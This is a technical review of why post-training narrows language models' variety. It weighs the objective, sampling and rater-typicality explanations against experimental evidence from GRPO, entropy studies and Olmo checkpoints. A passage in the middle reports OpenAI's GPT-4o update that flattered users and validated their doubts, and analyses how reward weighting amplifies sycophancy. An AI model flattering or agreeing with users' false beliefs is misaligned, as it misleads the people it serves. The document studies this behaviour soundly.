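Exact gradients include every possible response, but in practice training uses groups of only a few sampled responses. A response with probability p is absent from a group of K samples with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. With a group of eight, the chance that B is absent starts at 43% and rises to 80% when B's probability has fallen to 0.028, and to 91% at 0.012.

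Lochab and colleagues point out that a response that isn't sampled loses probability when the others gain, because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to 1. The table shows one update for each of three possible groups, all with six correct answers and two wrong ones. The updates use a learning rate of 1 and don't divide by the standard deviation.

| Group of eight | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|
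| 6 A, 0 B, 2 C | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| 5 A, 1 B, 2 C | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C | 0.100 | 0.103 |

In the first group, B's logit doesn't change, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. B still loses probability, because A gains more than C loses. This happens even though the group contains one copy of B, slightly more than its average of 0.8 per group.

A response that isn't sampled doesn't always lose probability. If C were the common answer and A were less likely than C, the first group would free more probability than A absorbed, so B would gain. The loss is therefore mainly a risk on questions the model already tends to get right.

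Groups that miss B also don't bias the average update, because the occasional group that contains it compensates. Kim and Barke calculate that a single appearance of a response with probability p in a group of K contributes 1/(Kp) times its average share, which is 12.5 times for a response with probability 0.01 in a group of eight. But training uses each question a limited number of times, and a response with probability 0.001 has an 85% chance of never appearing in twenty groups of eight. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible, which is true of most runs of ordinary length but not of the method in principle.

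Sampling noise can also start the process without any initial imbalance. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with GRPO on a task with three correct outputs and gave all outputs the same starting probability. One correct output, which could have been any of the three, turned up more often by chance, and training amplified its lead until it took over.

Wang and colleagues prove that the expected variety of a model's routes can keep shrinking even after the model stops making mistakes. Their version of the policy gradient gives every correct route a raw reward of 1 and subtracts no baseline, so it reinforces each sampled route even when all of them are correct. In GRPO, a group whose responses all get the same reward produces no update, so the result doesn't apply to GRPO once every group is correct.

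### Medium-sized groups can be the worst

A larger group is more likely to contain B, but it is also more likely to be mixed and so to change the model at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group is mixed yet misses a given set of correct answers. If μ is the probability of any correct answer and τ the probability of the rare ones, a group of N does this with probability

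(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

For B at the start of training, this gives a chance of 36% for groups of two, 52% for four, 41% for eight, 19% for sixteen and 3% for 32. The chance is lower for very small groups mostly because the model often learns nothing from them, and for large groups because they usually include B. The group size that puts B most at risk also changes during training. When B has fallen to 0.028 and C to 0.009, the chance is 2% for groups of two, 6% for eight and 10% for 32.

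Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size. They also measured what share of the initial correct probability belonged to responses that did not become less likely. This share was lowest at intermediate group sizes. It was nearly 100% for the largest groups, but these had 131,072 samples, far more than is practical for a language model.

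Their experiments with language models fit the lower part of this pattern. Groups of eight produced better single answers than groups of two, but a lower pass@256, on both competition mathematics and an instruction-following test. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because pass@256 can fall for other reasons and doesn't show which correct answers disappeared.

### The entropy mechanism

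Researchers often follow variety during training through the model's entropy, usually averaged over tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain its fall with a formula closely related to the one for log ratios. For a softmax policy, a small change Δz in the logits changes entropy by approximately

−Cov(log p, Δz),

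where the covariance is over samples from the policy. Entropy falls if the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. With the plain policy gradient, Δz is proportional to probability times advantage, and with the natural gradient to advantage alone.

At the start of the three-response example, entropy falls at a rate of 0.057 under the plain gradient. A and C lower it by 0.042 and 0.019, while B raises it by 0.004. Under the natural gradient, B's upward push is ten times as large, at 0.042, but entropy still falls, at a rate of 0.092. The covariance can therefore be positive even when the ratio of A to B stays at 6 to 1. Removing C alone also lowers entropy, so a fall in entropy shows that the distribution is becoming more concentrated, but not whether good responses are losing probability.

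Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. The covariance was positive most of the time, and they report that it matched the measured changes in entropy exactly. They also related performance R to entropy H with the fitted formula R = −a exp(H) + b, which implies that performance peaks at b − a when entropy reaches zero.

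Later tests support the general direction better than the exact match. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) recorded both versions of the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under five settings. The rank correlations with changes in entropy were generally small. They suspect the optimiser is the reason, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and they used AdamW. That is plausible, but they didn't check it by repeating the runs with plain gradient steps.

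Their experiments on advantages are closer to the feedback argument. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's probability and lowers that of the other tokens. Because likely tokens are sampled most often, positive advantages tend to concentrate probability, while negative ones tend to spread it out. Ordinary GRPO finished with an entropy of 0.018, compared with 0.015 for training only on tokens with non-negative advantages and 0.88 for training only on tokens with non-positive advantages.

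Intervening on the tokens with the highest covariance gives mixed results. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to Cui and colleagues' method, reports that a KL penalty on these tokens alone kept entropy over ten times higher than GRPO's plateau and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2. Jin and colleagues tested a related method, blocking updates on some high-covariance tokens, against blocking updates on the same proportion of positive-advantage tokens chosen at random. The targeted method preserved more entropy (0.21 against 0.06) and had a higher pass@64 on mathematics (75.8% against 73.1%). Covariance therefore seems to identify tokens that matter for entropy, but targeting them in this test didn't raise average accuracy, which was about 45% for both methods and for ordinary GRPO.

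The proposed exchange of entropy for performance has less support. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep entropy near its original level, and accuracy on mathematics still rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, as high as with ordinary GRPO. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods at two model sizes and found that their ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy or pass@64. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of a standard set of mathematics problems.

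Some of the fall in entropy also comes from clipping, the limit on how far one batch can change a token's probability. A typical upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability. A token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before its updates stop, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach the limit, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore limit the reinforcement of rare good tokens even when the model samples them. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it. Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 instead of removing it, and the final entropy went from 0.018 to 0.54.

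## The view that raters and reward signals favour typical responses

The first two explanations can hold even if A and B earn the same reward, but the third requires A to earn more. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, so a reward model fitted to their choices scores A above B. They call this preference typicality bias. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices more accurately would still have this bias, because the choices themselves are biased.

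The argument starts from cognitive psychology. People tend to like things more the more often they see them (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process (processing fluency).

### From a taste for the familiar to a sharper target

Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a response is by its log probability under a pretrained model, and write the reward as

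r(y) = r_true(y) + α log πref(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the response's real quality, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to a prompt. If A and B are equally good, their rewards differ only by α log(πref(A)/πref(B)). Substituting this gap into the ratio formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

log( π\*(A)/π\*(B) ) = (1 + α/β) log( πref(A)/πref(B) ).

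For all responses together, the target is proportional to

πref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference distribution in the same way as lowering the temperature does.

In the three-response example, setting α equal to β gives a power of 2, which raises the ratio of A to B from 6:1 to 36:1. A ends at 97.3% and B at 2.7%, compared with 14.3% for B when the rewards are equal. If α and β are both 0.1, a reward gap of only 0.18 between A and B produces this change. A weaker KL penalty now reduces B's share as well as C's. Halving β, for example, raises the power to 3 and the ratio of A to B to 216:1.

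The derivation uses the same model to measure what raters find familiar and as the reference for the KL penalty. In practice, the reference model has usually had some fine-tuning already, so the result is exact only if that model's probabilities match what raters find familiar.

### How large the bias is

The main measurement in *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether raters found the response with the higher average log probability per token more helpful. The fitted α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than the other response in its pair to one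 standard deviation more typical raised its predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. On all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a control variable, α was 0.46 and 0.49.

A second test covered four preference datasets: OpenAI's TL;DR summaries, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer-v2 and Skywork Preference. Five pretrained models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. This is weaker evidence because the test did not match the responses on quality, and pretrained models may assign higher probability to better answers. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so that result does not measure human preferences.

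The fitted values can't go straight into the formula for γ because the fit used average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. When two responses are both 200 tokens long, a per-token α of 0.57 is equivalent to about 0.003 on the whole-response scale. At β = 0.1 this gives a power of 1.03, which raises a ratio of 6 to 1 to only 6.3 to 1. At β = 0.01 the power is 1.29 and the ratio becomes 10 to 1. For 20-token responses, such as short jokes, the ratio at β = 0.01 would be almost 1,000 to 1. The effect of the measured bias could therefore range from barely noticeable for long answers under a stronger penalty to severe for short answers under a weak one.

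The matched pairs also probably differed in quality. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and the clearer one may well be more predictable too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier findings that text quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range. Very improbable text is often broken, and a rater who marks it down is not showing a bias. Some of the fitted α probably reflects real differences in quality, though probably not all of it does.

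Models increasingly stand in for human raters, so it matters whether they share typicality bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini had models from two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each judge 200 pairs of short stories, and controlled for length. When asked which story was better, the untuned OLMo-2 model favoured the more predictable one by about 2 percentage points on an average pair. The Zephyr models leaned slightly the other way, if at all. Post-training did not increase any judge's estimated preference for predictable stories by as much as one point, although the data could not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Typicality bias should do the most damage in fiction, because so many different stories are equally good. These results count against treating the bias as a property of every judge, though they don't show that human raters are free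 of it.

### Asking for several responses with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which for a single joke is a well-known one, but for a distribution is a varied set. They prove that such a response could reproduce the reference model's whole distribution, but the proof assumes that the model states the right probabilities. Experiments are needed to show how accurately models recover the distribution in practice.

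The table gives averages across the models tested. The first three rows measure embedding distance on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row gives the share of all valid answers that appeared in 100 responses to questions such as "Name a US state".

| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
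| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

With the new prompt, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as with single requests. Quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by 0.9 points out of 100 for poems, 2.8 for stories and 1.2 for jokes. Asked for one US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100 and named only one other state. With the new prompt, it named 20 states and answered "California" five times.

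Asking for a plain list accounts for most of this gain, between 59% and 95% of the improvement in each row. On a scale of 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the method did about as well as a prompt that asked for all the answers, and sometimes worse. Stated probabilities help more when some answers should be more common than others. *Verbalized Sampling* compared answers to the US state question with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.14 with stated probabilities and 0.44 with a plain list.

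The remedy's success gives little evidence about what caused the collapse. The reasoning behind the remedy requires only that the model has settled on the reference model's most likely response, which could happen under any of the three explanations.

### Models can describe what they cannot sample

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studied the same gap with simpler tasks. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time.

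The error measure was total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Across five tasks, eight prompts that asked for one sample per call had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52, even with step-by-step reasoning or an explicit sampling algorithm. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution at once, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, had errors of 0.03. Raising the temperature would not fix the single-sample errors, because on some tasks the top two logits differed by more than 14. A 70 to 30 split would then need a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

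In these tasks the prompt stated the correct distribution, so describing it took little more than copying. A test on 100 public-opinion questions was harder because the model had to know how Americans had answered. Asking once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22, while simulating 100 respondents one at a time gave an error of 0.46. *CogGym* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemini 3.1 Pro on psychology experiments. For text experiments, the median divergence from human responses was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when it was sampled repeatedly. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because ten samples per question would give a rough distribution even from a perfect sampler. The difference can still be extreme, as in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), where 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced two destinations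 and one request for a distribution produced about 35.

Post-training therefore leaves a good deal of the model's knowledge of alternatives intact, even when those alternatives almost never appear as single responses.

### Raters see only what the model already produces

A response's probability also affects the reward because it affects which responses raters see. Both responses in a pair usually come from the model, so raters seldom see a rare one. If B's probability were 0.001, about two pairs in a thousand would contain it.

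Appearing in few comparisons does not by itself lower B's reward. The Bradley-Terry model estimates how often a response wins when it appears, so a rare response that wins its few comparisons gets a high score. But the estimate is less precise. With two comparisons, the estimate for B is mostly noise, and with none, the reward model has to extrapolate from other responses. Typicality bias would then also shift rewards consistently in favour of typical responses.

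The problem can grow if developers collect new preferences on the trained model's outputs, because B is now rarer and the next dataset will contain less about it. A blog post, *The Diversity Problem in Preference Learning*, describes this as a feedback loop between what models produce and what people can vote for. The post includes no experiment, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides evidence for the first half of the loop. It found that models' ordinary responses were so alike that alignment methods had trouble learning even common human preferences from them. Raters can't express a preference for a kind of answer they aren't shown. Preferences became easier to learn when the researchers deliberately generated varied candidates.

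### How the weights on reward signals decide which response wins

Commercial developers usually combine several reward signals, and a response can score high on one and low on another. The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting" shapes a model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

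The outcome can be sensitive to how the reward signals are weighted. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while an agreeable one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has 30% of the weight, the candid response scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.62. At 45%, the scores are reversed. If β = 0.01 and the two responses are equally likely in the reference model, this change moves the target distribution from about 400 to 1 in favour of the candid response to about 400 to 1 against it.

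OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or a run without the new signal, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Offline evaluations and tests with a small number of users also looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The users' approval was weak reassurance because the new signal also rewarded approval.

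Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much a reward bias of this kind changes behaviour. Let p be the chance that the reference model agrees with a user's false belief, and let R be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses divided by its average over correcting ones. Their result implies that perfect optimisation changes the chance of agreement to

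pR / (pR + 1 − p).

Agreement increases whenever R is above 1. They trace such gaps to raters who favour agreement, and find them on a substantial fraction of the prompts they tested. They also argue that the effect almost disappears when the reference model is confident, because the change is proportional to p(1 − p). However, a confident reference model is good protection only when the reward gap is small relative to β. If agreeing responses all score 0.06 higher than correcting ones and β is 0.1, R is 1.8. A 1% chance of agreement then rises only to 1.8%, while a 50% chance rises to 65%. If β is 0.01, R is about 400, and the 1% chance rises to 80%.

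Favouring agreement with the user is a different bias from favouring familiar wording, and reward signals can also favour atypical responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. One reward signal had scored responses containing such words above otherwise similar ones. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's warning that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as fine-tuning or preference data. These cases all involve a small, consistent reward gap unrelated to quality, and typicality is one possible source of such a gap.

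### Loss of variety without raters

Typicality bias can't explain why equally correct answers disappear when a program assigns the reward. A check that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 has no term for familiarity, so α is zero and γ is 1. The route-finding models of Wang and colleagues lost all but one correct route per question with no rater involved. Shapira and colleagues point out that an automatic check can also be biased, but they treat that as a mistake in specifying the check.

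Jang and colleagues' comparisons suggest that other stages of training also make models worse at sampling from a stated distribution. In OLMo-2, the average sampling error was 0.24 in the untuned model. It rose to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, to 0.41 after DPO, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Only the DPO step trained on preferences, and it accounts for less than half of the total increase. In Mistral-7B, whose developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

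A defender of the typicality view could reply that people also write or choose the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and may choose familiar ones. That is possible, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset. But the reply extends the claim from raters' comparisons to all human-selected data, which the HelpSteer measurement does not cover. A more direct test would train one model on raters' preferences as they stand and another with the α log πref term subtracted from the reward, then compare their variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in the data and the variety of finished models, but did not run that comparison.

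## Which explanation fits the measured loss of variety

All three explanations predict that a trained model gives fewer kinds of answer, so a fall in variety does not favour any of them. They differ on when the fall should happen and which answers should remain. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own for the three-response example, where A starts out six times as likely as B.

| Explanation | A to B if a program gives both reward 1 | A to B if raters' choices set the rewards | What picks the winner |
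|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: training approaches its target distribution | 6 to 1 | 36 to 1 or 1 to 1, for a reward gap of 0.18 either way at β = 0.1 | Reference model and rewards |
| Sampling: common answers get more reinforcement | 34 to 1 once errors are down to 1% | The same, if A and B score equally | Early lead and luck |
| Typicality: raters prefer familiar text | 6 to 1 | 36 to 1, if α equals β | Familiarity |

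The sampling and typicality explanations can leave B with almost the same share (2.8% and 2.7%), so the finished model's answers would not distinguish them, though the conditions of training might. If sampling is responsible, A should pull ahead even when a program assigns the rewards, and repeated runs may end on different answers. If raters' taste is responsible, the effect should disappear when a program assigns the rewards. If the objective is responsible, the random seed should not affect the long-run result.

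None of the three explanations directly covers supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward and does not train the model on its own samples. This is a serious gap, because much of the measured loss of variety happens during that stage.

### The early argument about RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who writes as Janus, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. It described text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, the model gave nearly the same noncommittal answer every time, even at temperature 1. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the untuned davinci model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the answers soon became nonsense.

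Janus blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's loss of variety, then added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained the model that way. According to a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. The follow-up tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Its answers did not cluster on 97, and across four random-number prompts the untuned model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. One possible reason is that RLHF's KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

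A commenter on the follow-up objected that text-davinci-003's poems were much more alike than its predecessor's, and that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A model can vary its wording and still end up in the same place every time. The original post gives an example that Janus heard from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) later measured next-token variety and whole-output variety separately, and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. The follow-up therefore shows that a model can fixate on one number without RLHF, but it provides little evidence about whether RLHF narrows what models write about.

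Janus also noticed that text-davinci-002's favourite numbers seemed unrelated to those of the untuned models, including code-davinci-002, its probable starting point. This counts against the objective and sampling explanations, which both predict that, among equally rewarded answers, the one that starts out most probable usually becomes the favourite. Imitation of selected samples could explain the difference, because a model trained that way can pick up favourites from whatever produced the samples.

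### Two correct answers with the same reward

GX-Chen and colleagues ran a close equivalent of the A and B comparison on a real language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. A program gave reward 1 to either answer in the right format and 0 to anything else. They repeated the training with several random seeds and several strengths of KL penalty. Most runs learned to earn nearly the full reward, but all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two answers.

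Typicality cannot be the cause, because no rater took part. The objective explanation is also insufficient. With equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s at any β, so every run had the same target ratio. Yet most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the untuned model already produced more often, while some settled on 2. Something during training must therefore have determined which answer each run settled on. The sampling explanation fits this pattern, since it predicts that an early lead will usually grow but that luck can sometimes reverse it.

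If the untuned model had answered 1 almost every time, a run that always answered 1 would have been close to its target. That could explain many of the collapsed runs, but not those that ended on 2.

As in the three-response example, the KL penalty was probably too weak to keep the ratio from changing. If the reference model gives 1 four times as often as 2, the penalty for always answering 1 is only 0.007 even at β = 0.03, compared with a reward of 1.

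Runs with MARA, the paper's reward correction for rare answers, preserved variety much better, and many came close to an even split. Changing the target can therefore change the outcome, even when training does not follow the target exactly. But the correction also changes the updates. In GRPO, a group of 1s and 2s that all earn reward 1 produces no reward update, whereas the corrected rewards differ within the group and so produce one. MARA's success is therefore compatible with both the objective explanation and the sampling explanation.

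A second experiment in the paper suggests that training can stop well short of a concentrated target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, whose unequal scores usually imply a concentrated target. The average number of distinct answers among ten responses to a prompt went from 4.01 before ordinary GRPO to 3.96 after it, and embedding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.193. Both changes are small, and the first is well within the margin of error.

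### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

To find out which stage of training removes variety, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters. The developers trained three lines of models from the same base and published the model after each stage. Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly, both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning.

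The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories. They removed the reasoning and measured the embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
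| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which came before any training on rewards or preferences, accounts for nearly all of Think's loss of variety. The supervised examples came from only two similar models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model that imitates them will produce a narrow range of answers. Some of the narrowness in DeepSeek-R1's examples may still come from reinforcement learning, which was part of that model's own training.

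Instruct's figure of −38 is measured from the base model, but its supervised stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62 points. Training on examples from more sources raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, and DPO then cut it to 39%. Supervised fine-tuning can thus raise or lower variety, depending on the examples.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO reduced variety less in Think because little variety remained by then. That is plausible, but Think and Instruct also used different preference pairs. Some of Instruct's pairs came from a GPT model's judgements, so the 23 points can't be attributed to human raters' taste alone. The supervised data also differed in more than the number of teachers, and the researchers say only that the loss varied with the data's composition.

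### How much of the loss is fewer mistakes

Some of the missing variety was wrong answers, like C in the three-response example. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all answers and among only the correct ones. The table gives both measures for Instruct, including the values before and after its reinforcement learning stage. IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, GSM8K and the two MATH sets test mathematics, and MBPP and HumanEval test programming.

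| Task | All answers, base | All answers, final | Correct only, base | Correct only, after DPO | Correct only, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.074 |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
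| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

On HumanEval, variety fell by 0.318 across all answers but by only 0.032 among correct ones, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. On IFEval, most of the loss remained among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83% of the loss on IFEval to real narrowing, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. These shares depend on the method of calculation, and subtracting the averages in the table gives about 62% for MBPP.

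A comparison at equal accuracy confirms that some of the narrowing is real. Without its reasoning, the Think model's accuracy on MATH-Algebra fell to 49%, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were still about twice as varied, at 0.119 against 0.055. It also gained more from taking the most common of 16 answers, which raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think without reasoning.

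The last two columns of the table test the sampling explanation. The reinforcement learning stage used automatic checks and no KL penalty, so raters' taste played no part and no target fixed the ratio between correct answers. On GSM8K, variety among correct answers fell by almost half during this stage, as the sampling explanation predicts, but it hardly changed on the other five tasks. Accuracy rose by 20 points on both MATH sets, from 51% to 71% and from 23% to 43%, yet variety fell only slightly among correct algebra answers and rose slightly among correct geometry answers. These two tasks should have shown the effect clearly, because in the three-response example the probabilities of A and B diverge while training is removing C.

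The measurement could have missed some narrowing because it covers only problems with at least two correct answers, and harder problems enter the average as accuracy improves. Also, little variety was left to lose after DPO. Even so, the evidence from Instruct suggests that the feedback between sampling and reinforcement can be strong on one task and nearly absent on others.

Creative writing has no correct answers to separate from incorrect ones. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct, and most of the loss in embedding distance came at the supervised stage. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, so some of the lost stories were probably bad, but the judge may also like conventional stories. The RL-Zero models, whose training included no rewards for fiction,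 kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won only about half of their comparisons with it.

### Why RL-Zero is weak evidence for reinforcement learning

RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to variety. Most of these models learned little, and a model that has barely changed will have kept most of its variety. The base model solved 56.0% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, and the six RL-Zero models solved between 49.8% and 61.0%.

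Two of the six models improved substantially on the skill they trained for, but variety among correct answers rose in one and fell in the other. The model trained on following instructions raised its IFEval accuracy from 45% to 60%, while variety among its correct answers rose from 0.333 to 0.371. One of the models trained on code went from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval. The variety of all its answers rose slightly, but variety among its correct programs fell from the base model's 0.123 to 0.071. The base model's figure is based on little data because it solved so few of these problems. The instruction-following result is more reliable, and it counts against the claim by Sinha and colleagues that maximising average reward makes collapse inevitable.

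### Other evidence on which stage is responsible

Results from OLMo 2, the previous generation of the family, mostly agree with those from Olmo 3. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety by how hard a response is for a separate language model to predict from nine others to the same prompt. They multiplied this by a coherence score so that random text would not count as varied. On 150 general prompts, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. On a second set of 39 prompts, chosen to allow many different answers, the averages were 0.481, 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303, in the same order.

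Variety fell at every stage, but supervised fine-tuning accounts for 76% of the total fall on the first set and 63% on the second, while reinforcement learning accounts for at most 5% on either. The base model received each prompt as plain text and the tuned models received it in a chat format, so some of the first drop may come from the format. This difference would not affect the comparison between the later stages.

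Other measures attribute the loss differently across training stages. When Jang and colleagues tested how well OLMo 2 could sample from a stated distribution, supervised fine-tuning and DPO increased its error by similar amounts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Since supervised fine-tuning both raised and lowered variety within Olmo 3, these differences may come from the data more than the algorithm.

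Researchers can sometimes find the source of a repeated output. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. They also report that names such as Elias and Elara recur in fiction by models from several companies. Chance would not usually produce the same names in separate training runs, but shared or similar training data could, as could raters with similar tastes.

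There is less evidence for the typicality explanation. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training exploited and amplified implicit preference signals. This is close to the typicality explanation, but a preference for certain openings need not be a preference for familiar ones. The most direct evidence is still Zhang and colleagues' measurement of what raters prefer, which does not show how much variety that preference removes.

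### Models can also be too varied

The studies of Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 compare models with their base model, so any drop in variety counts as a loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people instead, dividing the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied.

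The study covered four instruction-tuned models, two from Qwen and two from Gemma. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, which were scored by the average similarity between programs instead of exact matches, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied. Losing variety could therefore bring a model closer to people on some tasks.

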